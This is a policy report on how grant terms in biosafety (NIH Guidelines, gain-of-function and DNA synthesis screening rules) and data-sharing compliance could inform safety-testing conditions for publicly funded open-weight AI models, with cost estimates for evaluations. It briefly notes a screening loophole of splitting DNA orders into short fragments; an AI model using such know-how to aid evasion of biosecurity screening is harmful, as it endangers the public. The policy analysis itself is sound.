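The current rules are the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules, a category that covers most genetic engineering. Despite the name, they are compulsory for any institution that receives NIH money for such work. NIH's grant terms, in the section *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, extend them to every such project at the institution, whoever funds it. If a university has one NIH grant to modify mouse cells, for example, another laboratory there that modifies bacteria for a private company has to follow the Guidelines too.

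The institution accepts the Guidelines when it accepts the award. It then sets up a standing biosafety committee and registers it with NIH. Scientists submit their experiments to the committee, which checks that the procedures, staff and facilities are adequate. If there is a serious accident, the institution must tell NIH within 30 days, or immediately if a worker in a high-containment laboratory may have had contact with the agent.

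If the institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its grants for this research. NIH can also require the institution to get NIH approval for any or all of its genetic engineering projects. The second penalty is milder, so it is probably easier to use, but it still slows down scientists who did nothing wrong. University administrators therefore have a reason to supervise even the laboratories that NIH doesn't fund.

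NIH's grant terms refer to the April 2024 Guidelines "or latest revision", so NIH can update the rules without rewriting every award. NIH writes the Guidelines itself, whereas the EU's grants rely on a law that legislators control. A funder of AI models could likewise refer to the latest version of a list of approved tests, since such tests probably go out of date faster than laboratory practice.

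In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the Guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, including toxins and unmodified germs that cause disease in people. The policy would cover biohazard research at any institution that receives NIH funding, even if NIH doesn't fund that research, and it would apply to existing awards. NIH took comments until 19 October. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the Guidelines still apply.

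The draft is stricter than the Guidelines about records and more relaxed about low-risk work. According to NIH (2026), an official would sign a written assurance that the institution will comply, which would need NIH's approval and last four years. The institution would post every accident report on its website but send only the more serious ones to NIH. Unlike the Guidelines, the draft would let a single committee member approve some low-risk experiments, such as those with well-characterised cell lines.

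### The 2024 dual-use policy and Executive Order 14292

The Guidelines mainly deal with accidents. Other US policy covers dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate research whose results someone could misuse to cause serious harm. Related rules covered experiments that make dangerous pathogens more likely to cause a pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the White House combined the two into a single policy in 2024.

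That policy encouraged scientists and institutions to watch for computational models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen or toxin. It did not make this a condition of funding, so a federally funded developer of a biological AI model could ignore the advice and still be in compliance.

Universities prepared for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

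The order also set out new terms for life-science grants. Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research Trump EO Tracker* lists four:

- The recipient agrees that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay.
- The recipient certifies that it does not run or fund certain risky research in foreign countries, including dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful.
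- A violation by one grant recipient may count as a violation by that person's employer.
- Violators may lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

The word "material" comes from the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times what the government lost, plus penalties, and a whistleblower can bring the case and keep a share. But the false statement has to be material, meaning that it could have influenced the payment. By accepting the grant term, a university largely concedes in advance that its certificate is material. A false certificate could then lead to a fraud case as well as breach the grant.

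### What replaced the 2024 policy

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this as research with any of seven outcomes, such as helping an agent spread, making it resistant to treatment or recreating an extinct agent, if the result could seriously harm society. Agencies can still fund work that might lead to one of these outcomes, but only after an independent body reviews it.

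Before applying for funding for any life-science project, the lead scientist must state in writing whether it falls under either definition. The institution certifies the statement and the agency checks it. If the project might be dangerous, the scientist and the institution write a safety plan and a full assessment of the risks and benefits. The independent body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. It can also audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists say their work is not dangerous.

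The scientist must keep checking the project after the award. If the project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The policy also applies to work that the government doesn't fund, but less firmly than the NIH Guidelines do. An institution with federal life-science money must look for potentially dangerous research paid for by others and report it to its main federal funder every year. Institutions with no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures, and not doing so may count against them if they apply for federal money later. Stopping privately funded research would require a new law.

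Much of this has yet to be implemented, and agencies have until mid-January 2027 to add the new terms to their awards. In July, NIH told grantees in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it was working on implementation with the rest of the government. The suspension of potentially dangerous projects that Trump ordered in 2025 continues until agencies issue their guidance and the review process is running.

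The new policy is hardly stricter than the old one on computational models. It applies when a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent designed by a computer. It does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even when scientists use a model to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology. The policy therefore wouldn't stop an American grantee from training and publishing a successor to Evo 2 that could design human viruses, although it might stop the grantee from making one of the viruses.

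### Buying DNA only from suppliers that screen

Scientists often order synthetic DNA online from companies that make it to specification. A company can screen an order by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and by checking who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. Companies had screening software by the mid-2000s, but its use was voluntary. Screening costs money, so companies that screened had to compete with others that avoided the expense.

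In April 2024 the White House used grants to change the market for synthetic DNA and RNA. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, explains that recipients of federal life-science funding could buy these products only from suppliers that followed the Framework. The same rule covered benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the laboratory. The government did not need to regulate the suppliers directly, because it paid for much of what their customers bought.

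The condition was easy for scientists to meet. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024), from 26 April 2025 a buyer could check the supplier's website for a statement that it followed the Framework. Universities passed the duty to individual scientists. Rutgers, for example, told its lead researchers that they were responsible for compliance, and also required them to use vendors that had passed the university's own risk assessment.

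The weak point was that suppliers vouched for themselves. Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, written for an advocacy group, asked the White House to add audits and red-teaming. By then Executive Order 14292 had already required a replacement. It arrived on 5 November 2026, which was 15 months after the deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington. The two versions differ mostly in how anyone would know that a supplier screens:

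| | 2024 Framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of screening | Supplier's own public statement | Screening system verified by the US standards agency, NIST |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides (DNA letters), falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Record-keeping | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules on their sale | Machine must also refuse jobs that a verified system has not authorised |
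| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science money | Recipients of federal life-science money |

NIST will also red-team suppliers and their screening systems, which will report suspicious orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. The penalties match those in the July policy, including possible liability under the False Claims Act and up to five years without federal funding. The government is phasing in the requirements, which take full effect in October 2027, so there is no record yet of how well verification works.

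The main limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that a private laboratory can still buy from a company that doesn't screen. Suppliers that sell to both grant-funded and private buyers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for it. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Washington think tank FAI, presents an open letter in which DNA manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in asking for screening to be required by law. NTI points to bills in both chambers of Congress that could require it.

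A purchase condition can also affect foreign suppliers, which must meet it to sell to American grantees. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. That is plausible, but the new policy is too recent to show whether it will happen.

Biosecurity experts see other gaps in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, quoted in the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), welcomes the policy but warns that an attacker could order many DNA pieces shorter than 50 letters from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them for new ones.

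### Too few reviews, then too many

The biggest problem with the older dual-use terms was deciding which projects they covered. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, gave special review to proposals that agencies "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the department develop and document a standard for that phrase. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, published by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of this research, quotes a GAO official who said that only three projects had gone forward for review. The count covers about five years.

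GAO's complaint was that nobody could tell whether three was the right number, as it could be if very few proposals involved such pathogens. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the department had still not carried out the 2023 recommendation in December 2025, and that it shares its count of higher-risk projects with other federal officials but not with the public. The department's inaction is unusual, since agencies had carried out all but nine of the 58 recommendations GAO has made on the safety and security of pathogen research over the past decade.

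After the 2025 order, officials seem to have made the opposite error. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the government paused 40 projects in 2025 over possible dangerous gain-of-function work. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the 40 studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. The three referrals and the 40 pauses came under different rules, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Still, a vague definition let officials send almost nothing to review in one period and stop a good deal of ordinary medical research in another.

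The 2026 policy tries to define when an experiment "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome. Relevant experts must expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. This is better than leaving the term undefined, but experts could easily disagree about what "non-trivial" means. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Gronvall called it an attempt to chill all research on infectious diseases. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also mentions supporters of tighter rules who fear that the wording will complicate matters.

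Reliable figures on workload and cost are scarce. The 2026 policy gives some idea of the scale, because scientists and institutions must make a statement for every federal life-science proposal, including the great majority that pose no special danger, and institutions must run annual training and keep records of it. Esvelt expects the DNA policy alone to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers. Gillum and Moritz, in *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*, warn that rules like these could overburden institutions with few resources and look thorough on paper while adding little protection. Both work in research compliance, so they know the problem well but also have a professional interest in better-funded compliance offices.

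NIST's duties under the DNA policy depend on available funding. According to 王, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy praised the move from voluntary to verified screening but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Without enough staff to verify screening, the system could return to self-certification.

### What a funder could borrow for AI models

The scope of the NIH Guidelines would also work well for AI grants. A funder could require tests of every open-weight model that a recipient releases during the award, whoever paid for the model. Otherwise a developer could avoid the condition by charging a risky model to a different budget. The same reasoning applies in biology, where a leaked virus is just as dangerous if a company paid for the experiment.

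If the rule applied to a whole university, it could cover many small models published by students and staff, most of them minor adaptations of models that anyone can already download. Requiring a full set of tests for each would repeat the mistake of overloading biosafety officers with paperwork about harmless projects. NIH's draft suggests letting one qualified person approve work in listed low-risk classes. For models, such a class might cover adaptations that add no new scientific data and do not raise test scores.

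Sanctions would carry over too, because a funder can still impose them after a model is released. Losing federal grants for five years is a serious penalty for a university that depends on them, but it would matter less to a company that received one award of computing time and doesn't expect another.

The False Claims Act would help only if the recipient certified something that could be clearly false, such as that named testers had run a specific test on a version of the model with its safeguards removed and obtained a particular score. A whistleblower in the laboratory would know whether that was true. A statement that a model "poses no serious risk" is an opinion, and a developer who had run one easy test could make it in good faith.

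Severe penalties also make vague definitions more harmful. A researcher who could lose five years of funding over an unclear rule will avoid any work that might break it, as Gronvall fears infectious disease scientists will do. "Dangerous capability" is no clearer than "dangerous gain-of-function" unless the funder specifies which harms count and how much help a model must give in causing them. One advantage of models is that developers can test a finished model before release, whereas scientists often can't know what an experiment will produce until they do it.

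The condition on DNA purchases is harder to copy for AI models. A funder could require grantees to build only on tested open-weight models, to encourage other developers to test theirs. But a DNA company loses a sale when a grantee goes elsewhere, while most open-weight developers charge nothing for a download, so the pressure on them would be weaker. The plan for NIST to verify the screening systems is more useful. A government that required model tests through grants could similarly check the evaluators, for example by giving them a model with known abilities and seeing whether they detect those abilities.

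DNA screening could also limit the damage from a biological model that should not have been released. Someone who used the model to design a virus would still need the DNA, and a supplier might refuse the order. NTI wants Congress to have NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences, since these may not closely resemble any known pathogen. Some hazards lack this protection, such as malicious software, which someone can write with a model without ordering any materials.

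Biosafety terms that depend on stopping work cannot be applied to a model once it is public. In biology, an agency can suspend a laboratory's funding, an institution can close the laboratory, and scientists can destroy the samples. The duty to halt dangerous work and report it within 24 hours applies only while the scientist still controls the material. A model developer has that control during training and testing but loses it at release. The funder can still audit the developer's claims afterwards, and more easily than in biology, because anyone can download the weights and repeat the tests. If the audit finds a problem, however, the funder can only penalize the developer.

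The independent review in the July policy would therefore have to come before a model's release, and the schedule would need to be shorter. Biologists can wait 90 days for a recommendation because they haven't started the experiment. Ai2 releases models much more often than every 90 days, so if each had to wait that long, several would be waiting at once. The policy allows 30 days for expedited reviews, in emergencies or when national security requires it. Thirty days would be a more realistic limit for most models, with one review covering all the versions in a family.

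## Data-sharing terms and how well grantees keep them

There are few public figures on how often laboratories keep biosafety terms. The evidence is better for terms that require researchers to share their work, because anyone can check whether a paper, a trial's results or a dataset is online. NIH has a separate policy for each, according to its *Request for Information* (2026), and other large funders have similar policies. Grantees have kept some of these terms about nine times in ten and others about one time in four. The reasons for this difference matter to a funder that asks model developers for safety plans, because researchers have filed data-sharing plans for years and often not followed them.

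### The NIH data plan

NIH's Data Management and Sharing Policy took effect on 25 January 2023. It replaced a 2003 policy that applied only to large awards, and it covers all NIH-funded research that produces scientific data. NIH (2020) defines scientific data as the recorded facts, published or not, that other scientists would need to validate and replicate the findings.

Applicants submit a plan with the proposal, setting out which data they will share and where. NIH staff decide whether the plan is acceptable. The outside scientists who score the proposal may comment on the budget for data sharing, but their comments don't affect the score. Once NIH approves the plan and makes the award, the plan becomes a term of the award. Researchers must then share the data when they publish or by the end of the award, whichever comes first.

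If grantees don't keep their data-sharing terms, NIH can add special conditions to the award or end it. After the award is over, NIH can still count the failure against the institution when it applies for more money.

NIH expects "appropriate" data sharing and accepts legal, ethical and technical reasons for sharing less, so a researcher with an acceptable reason can promise very little and still comply. Many people who commented on the draft policy had wanted sharing to be the default, with exceptions only for good reasons.

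In a 2019 draft of the policy, NIH proposed to collect plans only from applicants it was about to fund. Commenters pointed out that applicants couldn't budget for data sharing before they had planned it, so NIH asked for the plan with the application. Grantees can charge staff time and repository fees to the award, but they must spend the money before the award ends, even if it pays for storage afterwards. According to Becker Medical Library's *Updated Resources for 2026 NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan Format*, an NIH official said in June 2026 that the agency was seriously considering a return to the 2019 proposal, because staff don't review plans until applicants are about to be funded.

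The plans became much shorter in 2026. NIH (2026) reported that its staff had evaluated more than 1,100 plans and found most acceptable, though many were too long and full of unnecessary detail. Since 25 May, applicants have filled in a form of mostly yes-or-no questions, partly so that NIH can monitor compliance more easily. Applicants state whether there will be "maximum appropriate sharing" of the data behind the findings. Few are likely to answer no, and it would be hard to prove later that a yes was false. They also state whether researchers will share the data by the time of publication, which is much easier to check.

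NIH's *2026 Pilot Data Management and Sharing Plan Format Available* (2026) says that the policy has not changed, only how NIH carries it out. But one of the changes is substantial. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026), grantees no longer need permission to change an approved plan, and since October they have reported changes in their annual progress report instead.

### NSF and Horizon Europe

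NSF's plan now works in much the same way. Duke University Libraries' *Changes to Federal Data Management and Sharing Plans* (2026) explains that since January 2026 NSF has expected researchers to share the data behind a paper when the paper comes out, and to specifically request any exceptions. The plan is a term of the award. According to UCF College of Sciences (2026), applicants have filled it in as a web form since April, and to submit a proposal they must complete the form or justify its absence.

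NSF also gives researchers a small reward for sharing papers. Under its *Policies and Procedures*, a paper can appear in a project's annual report only after the researchers have deposited it in NSF's public repository. Researchers want credit for their papers, so NSF doesn't have to remind them to deposit.

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, asks applicants to outline how they will handle data. Projects that win funding normally submit a full plan within the first six months and update it as they go. By then the researchers know more about their data, but they have also received some of the money.

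### Free access to papers, and what happened when funders held back money

Many funders require open access, meaning that anyone can read the resulting papers for free. In 2018 the information scientists Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto published a study in Nature of about 1.3 million papers covered by the rules of 12 funders in North America and Europe. Winter's *Compliance with Open Access Policy in Canada* reports that about two-thirds of the papers were free to read. The rate was about 90% for papers funded by NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, but only about 23% for those funded by Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council.

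Some of this gap could reflect different habits in medicine and the social sciences, but Larivière and Sugimoto found that compliance varied more by funder than by discipline. They attributed the difference to enforcement, deadlines and infrastructure. NIH and Wellcome asked grantees to link to free versions of their papers in final reports, and compliance was higher where researchers had to deposit a paper on publication instead of some time later. NIH also has its own repository, PubMed Central.

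Grantees don't always deposit their work, even when a repository exists. Canada's health research agency supported a Canadian version of PubMed Central, but researchers deposited only 4% of the studies the agency funded, and the site closed in 2018. Winter notes that the agency asked grantees for links to their papers, but that it was unclear what would happen to those who didn't provide them.

Wellcome's record shows more directly what enforcement can do, because for years the charity had a rule that papers must be free to read but did not enforce it. Chemistry World's *UK charitable foundation will cut the grants of scientists* reports that 45% of the papers still broke the rule after more than five years. In June 2012 Wellcome announced that it would withhold the final payment on a grant if the papers did not comply. That payment was typically 10% of the total, according to Bio-IT World's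 *Wellcome Trust Gets Tough With Grantees Who Spurn Open Access* (2012). Wellcome would also ignore closed papers when judging a researcher's record and give no new grants to anyone in breach.

Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don't comply with open-access policy* (2014) reports that Wellcome withheld 63 payments in about a year, and that compliance with its open-access policy rose from 55% in March 2012 to 69% in 2014. NIH began delaying payments in July 2013, and its compliance rate rose from 75% to 82%.

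Neither funder had a comparison group, and open access was already spreading, so the sanctions probably didn't cause the whole rise. But Wellcome had reached only 55% compliance after five years of an unenforced rule, and it gained 14 points in the next two. Withholding the 63 payments probably also influenced researchers who heard about it and whose own payments weren't withheld.

### Results of clinical trials

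US law requires researchers to post the results of most trials of drugs and medical devices on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of finishing. NIH policy extends this requirement to all the trials it funds. By law, agencies must also check that a grantee has posted the results before releasing more money, and must allow 30 days to post any that are missing. The written rules therefore already included the check and the sanction that worked for Wellcome.

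*The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial* (2022), an audit by the US health department's (HHS) Office of Inspector General, covers all 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020. NIH scientists ran half of the trials, and universities, hospitals and other outside institutions ran the rest.

| Results | NIH's own trials | Trials at outside institutions |
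|---|---|---|
| On time | 20 | 15 |
| Late | 11 | 1 |
| Not submitted | 5 | 20 |

NIH scientists started getting reminders about six months before the deadline, and NIH sent notices to 15 of the 16 who missed it. Outside institutions got no reminders. Of the 21 that missed the deadline, only one received a notice from NIH's central grants policy office, and that institution submitted its results 299 days late.

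NIH could have withheld money but didn't. An official told the auditors that this would have stopped funding to the entire institution, so the agency preferred to work with university staff. Of the 37 researchers or institutions that had broken the rule, 21 started another NIH-funded trial before handing in the missing results. Some of them had trouble with ClinicalTrials.gov, which was hard to use and required results in a different format from the one in their proposals.

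NIH tightened both systems. In January 2022 it adopted rules for its own scientists, with penalties ranging from refusing to approve their next trial to dismissal. Later that year, NIH told the auditors that every NIH scientist who owed results had since reported them. This is NIH's own account and covers only a few months, but it is a big change from 20 out of 36.

When an outside institution submits its annual grant report, NIH now automatically compares its own records with ClinicalTrials.gov and doesn't issue the next award until the institution has fixed any problem. In March 2023, the HHS Office of Inspector General closed its recommendations as implemented, but it has not published a new count, so it is unclear how much the check has helped.

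Wellcome has also struggled with trial results, despite its success with papers. It checked the trials in grants awarded since May 2018. Researchers had registered 124 of the 126 that had started recruiting, 30 of them late. Of the 56 trials that had finished by September 2023, researchers had posted summary results within a year for only 14. Another 20 were overdue, and most of the rest still had time left. Wellcome gives grantees "reasonable time" to respond to a warning, and those who ignore it can't apply again.

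Wellcome's check also depended on researchers filling in the registry properly. Only 30 of the trials listed both Wellcome and the grant number, and 60 listed neither. Staff had to email researchers to ask how their trials were going, and the researchers for ten trials never replied.

### Data that researchers had promised to share

Grantees' record is worst on data sharing. Couture, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *A funder-imposed data publication requirement seldom inspired data sharing*, studied projects funded by the council that manages the settlement from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. The council required grantees to make their data public within a year of collecting them, but did not say where or how. Between 2012 and 2014, a team of four, only one of them full-time, tried to collect data from 315 projects and offered researchers help with formatting and documentation.

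The team got data from 81 projects, or 26%. The data from 21 of these were too poorly documented to publish. Only four researchers declined to share and three asked for money, while 17 datasets had been lost. In most of the other cases the team either couldn't reach the researcher or got a reply and then heard nothing more. The council had collected some of the data itself in the 1990s but had since lost that collection.

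There is no sign that adding a formal data-sharing rule to the grant terms helped by itself. The council introduced one in the mid-1990s, and Couture and colleagues recovered data from 24% of the projects completed after that, slightly less than the overall rate. They attribute the fall to other factors, and the rule is unlikely to have made people less willing to share.

Requests for data from published papers have had similar results. Couture and colleagues cite five earlier studies in which researchers obtained between 10% and 44% of the data they sought. *Supporting researcher compliance*, an October 2026 study of how well institutions have prepared for the NIH policy, says that before the policy up to 93% of researchers failed to honour their data-sharing statements, often by not replying to requests.

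*An assessment of data and code sharing in research*, published in August 2026, cites a review of 105 studies of medical research. On average, 8% of papers declared their data public, but only 2% had data that were actually available. Declarations became more common over the years, but actual availability did not.

*Who Funds Open Data Sharing?* (Lawrimore, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent count, but it covers only what papers declare. It used software to look for data-sharing statements in 951,949 biomedical papers from January 2024 to June 2025. It found them in 8.7% of all papers, 16.4% of those funded by NIH, 17.3% of those funded by the European Commission, 20.3% of those funded by NSF and 22.1% of those funded by Wellcome. Many of the NIH papers probably came from grants that predate the 2023 policy, so the NIH figure is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of how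 well the plan works.

Some journals did far better than any large funder. In the leading ones, 70% to 86% of papers had such a statement. These journals can refuse to publish a paper until the authors have deposited the data, at a time when the authors badly want to be published. Journals also differ by field, and genetics has long had well-organised public databases. Lawrimore and colleagues caution that their figures don't show what any policy caused.

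### Why grantees kept some terms and not others

No study has separated the effects of checks, sanctions, repositories and money, and funders with high compliance tended to combine several of these. The cases still differ enough to suggest which mattered most.

A funder can't penalise a breach it hasn't noticed, and many funders don't check data plans at all. *Neither carrots nor sticks?*, a 2022 study based on interviews with funding agencies, found that they usually had no systematic review of whether researchers followed their plans. One interviewee said of the plans, "we don't follow it up". Some terms are also easier to check than others. A funder can quickly see whether a link to a paper works, but someone has to open a dataset and understand it to know whether it is complete. This is probably a large part of why Wellcome did so much better with papers than with trial results.

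Withholding money seems to work when the amount is small enough that the funder will actually withhold it. Wellcome could hold back a tenth of one grant without much trouble. NIH considered its sanction for unreported trials too severe to use, because it would have applied to a whole institution. The biosafety penalties described in the previous section could also prove too severe to use, since they can cost a recipient up to five years of federal funding.

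Having a repository available also helps. Researchers funded by NIH and Wellcome had one for papers, while the Exxon Valdez council left grantees to find their own. But the closure of Canada's repository shows that researchers don't use one just because it exists.

Paying for the work has the least evidence of making a difference. Hardly any of the Alaskan researchers asked for money, though some of those who stopped replying may have lacked time or staff. The main argument for a budget line is fairness, since grantees have a good excuse for not doing unfunded work.

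### What this means for a model's safety plan

A funder that copied the NIH policy for AI models would ask each applicant for a safety plan, approve it and make it a term of the award. This would cost little, but the plan could easily end up like the Alaskan council's rule, with an applicant promising to "test the model appropriately before release", a programme officer accepting this, and nobody looking at it again. The EU's call for the project that became OpenEuroLLM used almost the same words, asking for "appropriate testing procedures".

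The new NIH form suggests how to write questions whose answers are easier to check. Asking whether the developer will take safety seriously is useless, because everyone will say yes. It would be better to ask which tests will be run, who will run them, whether they will include a version of the model with its safeguards removed, and where the results will go. The funder can later compare each answer with what happened.

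Test results would have to be checked before each model release, because a yearly check like NIH's would come too late for most of Ai2's releases. By February 2022, researchers had submitted 14 of the 25 sets of trial results that the audit found missing, and those results were still useful to doctors. Test results for an open-weight model can't wait that long. Developers are also most eager to complete the check before a release, just as authors are while waiting for a journal's decision.

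Holding back the final payment has the same weakness, because it would probably get the report written but not necessarily before the release. *Data Sharing Goals for Nonprofit Funders of Clinical Trials* suggests that charities withhold part of the money until researchers reach agreed points in their data-sharing plans, perhaps with a neutral third party involved. For a model, a funder could hold back one instalment, or one block of supercomputer time, until it has the test results. The amount should be modest and affect only that project, so that the funder will actually withhold it. Once a developer has received everything, the funder has nothing left to withhold, so it should keep something back until after the last planned release.

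NIH lets grantees change their data-sharing plans without permission, which makes sense because switching repositories does little harm. The same rule for safety plans would let a developer drop a difficult test and mention it months later in an annual report. A funder could let developers change staff and schedules without permission but require approval before they remove or weaken a test.

The funder would also need to give developers a secure place to send full reports, a standard format and a public page for the main findings. Full reports could not all be open to everyone, as ClinicalTrials.gov is, because some might describe how a model helped with a weapon. The Apertus team has already written a review that it shares on request, which it could deposit there. A standard format would help avoid the poor documentation that made 21 Alaskan datasets unusable.

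An automatic check would be fairly easy to build, because most open-weight models appear on a few public websites such as Hugging Face. Software could look for new models from a funded developer and match them with the reports on file. This would work only if developers put the grant number on each model's page, and Wellcome's experience suggests many would forget. The funder could require the number before counting a model in the project's annual report, as NSF does with papers.

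Such a check would confirm that a report exists but not that the testing was good. In this respect a safety test is more like a dataset than a paper, and the gap between declared and actual data sharing suggests that some reports would be thin. The funder would have to read at least some of them and repeat a few of the tests while the team was still together, since the Alaskan study found that the usual obstacle years later was people not replying, rather than refusing.

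NIH's data policy exempts infrastructure development, which makes sense because building a laboratory produces no scientific data. But NSF's award for Olmo is an infrastructure award, so a safety-testing requirement with the same exemption would not cover one of the few American grants that pay for a large open model.

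## What testing costs and who could pay

A developer can keep a promise to test a model only if someone pays for the test. Evaluators rarely publish their prices, and the publicly available figures range from less than a dollar for one run of a small automated test to $1.9 million for a laboratory trial. A funder that requires "testing" without specifying what kind could be asking for two weeks of an engineer's time or for work that costs more than most research grants.

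### What each kind of test costs

Running a question set is cheap. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects published costs for many AI tests, including HELM, a Stanford collection of 42 groups of tasks. In 2022, running all of HELM on one open model took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours. At the article's rate of $2.50 an hour for an H100, that would cost $1,350 to $10,500.

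There is no public price for running WMDP, the question set the Apertus team used, but it should need far less computing than HELM. Most of the cost is the engineer's time to set up the test, prepare a copy of the model that does not refuse questions and check the results. Two weeks of that work would cost $15,000 at an assumed $1,500 a day, including overheads.

Hacking tests usually cost more because each task takes the model many steps. For general multi-step tests, Hugging Face lists prices from under $1 to about $9,500 per model. One project spent about $40,000 running nine models once on each of nine benchmarks, or about $4,400 per model. Running everything eight times would cost about $36,000 per model. Repeated runs matter in a misuse test because an attacker who fails can try again, so the tester needs to know whether the model ever succeeds.

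Building a new test costs much more than running an old one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to make. Hacking tests can also be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten of them could cost up to $1 million.

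Experts who probe a model by hand don't publish a price for testing a single open model. The nearest figures are in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four levels of outside audit for large AI companies. It estimates that the lightest, which takes from several weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next $1 million or more, "with very high uncertainty". These audits are broader than a test of one model because they also cover the company's safety procedures.

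A smaller assessment would be enough for most publicly funded models. Three specialists working for 20 business days would cost $90,000 at the same assumed daily rate. Charnock and colleagues reserve their most generous category for assessments longer than 20 business days.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has published more detailed prices. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists the six parts:

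| Subject | Value |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
| Loss of human control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Wider social harms, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing models that act on their own | €1.08 million |

According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), a group led by the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI won the three-year weapons contract. At the advertised value, six organisations would share about €600,000 a year to hold workshops, build tests, probe models and brief officials. Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the AI Office can also order uplift studies, but a single laboratory trial could cost nearly as much as the whole contract.

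That estimate comes from the trial by Hong and colleagues, which cost $1.9 million according to METR. This is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants, or $80 for each scheduled hour in the laboratory. The trial also took four people more than a year. A researcher who helped run it concludes in METR's account that skilled staff are harder to find than money.

A trial on computers needs no laboratory. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices, but the cost of their study isn't public. If each person worked 40 hours at the laboratory trial's $80 an hour, a similar study would cost about $180,000. The actual cost could easily be half or twice that, because a computer trial saves on equipment but spreads the design cost over fewer people.

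Repeated testing adds to all these costs. The research group EleutherAI published 2,464 checkpoints of its Pythia models, and Hugging Face cites a warning that testing every checkpoint can cost more than training. Requiring tests of every Olmo checkpoint could therefore use a lot of the project's computing budget, even though each test is cheap.

Testers may also want to train a private copy on hazardous material and test it again. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on eight H100s for three days would cost about $1,400 in computing. Paying the three specialists for two more weeks to choose the material and judge the answers would add $45,000.

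Nobody could afford a new human trial for every version of a model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift from cheaper tests:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

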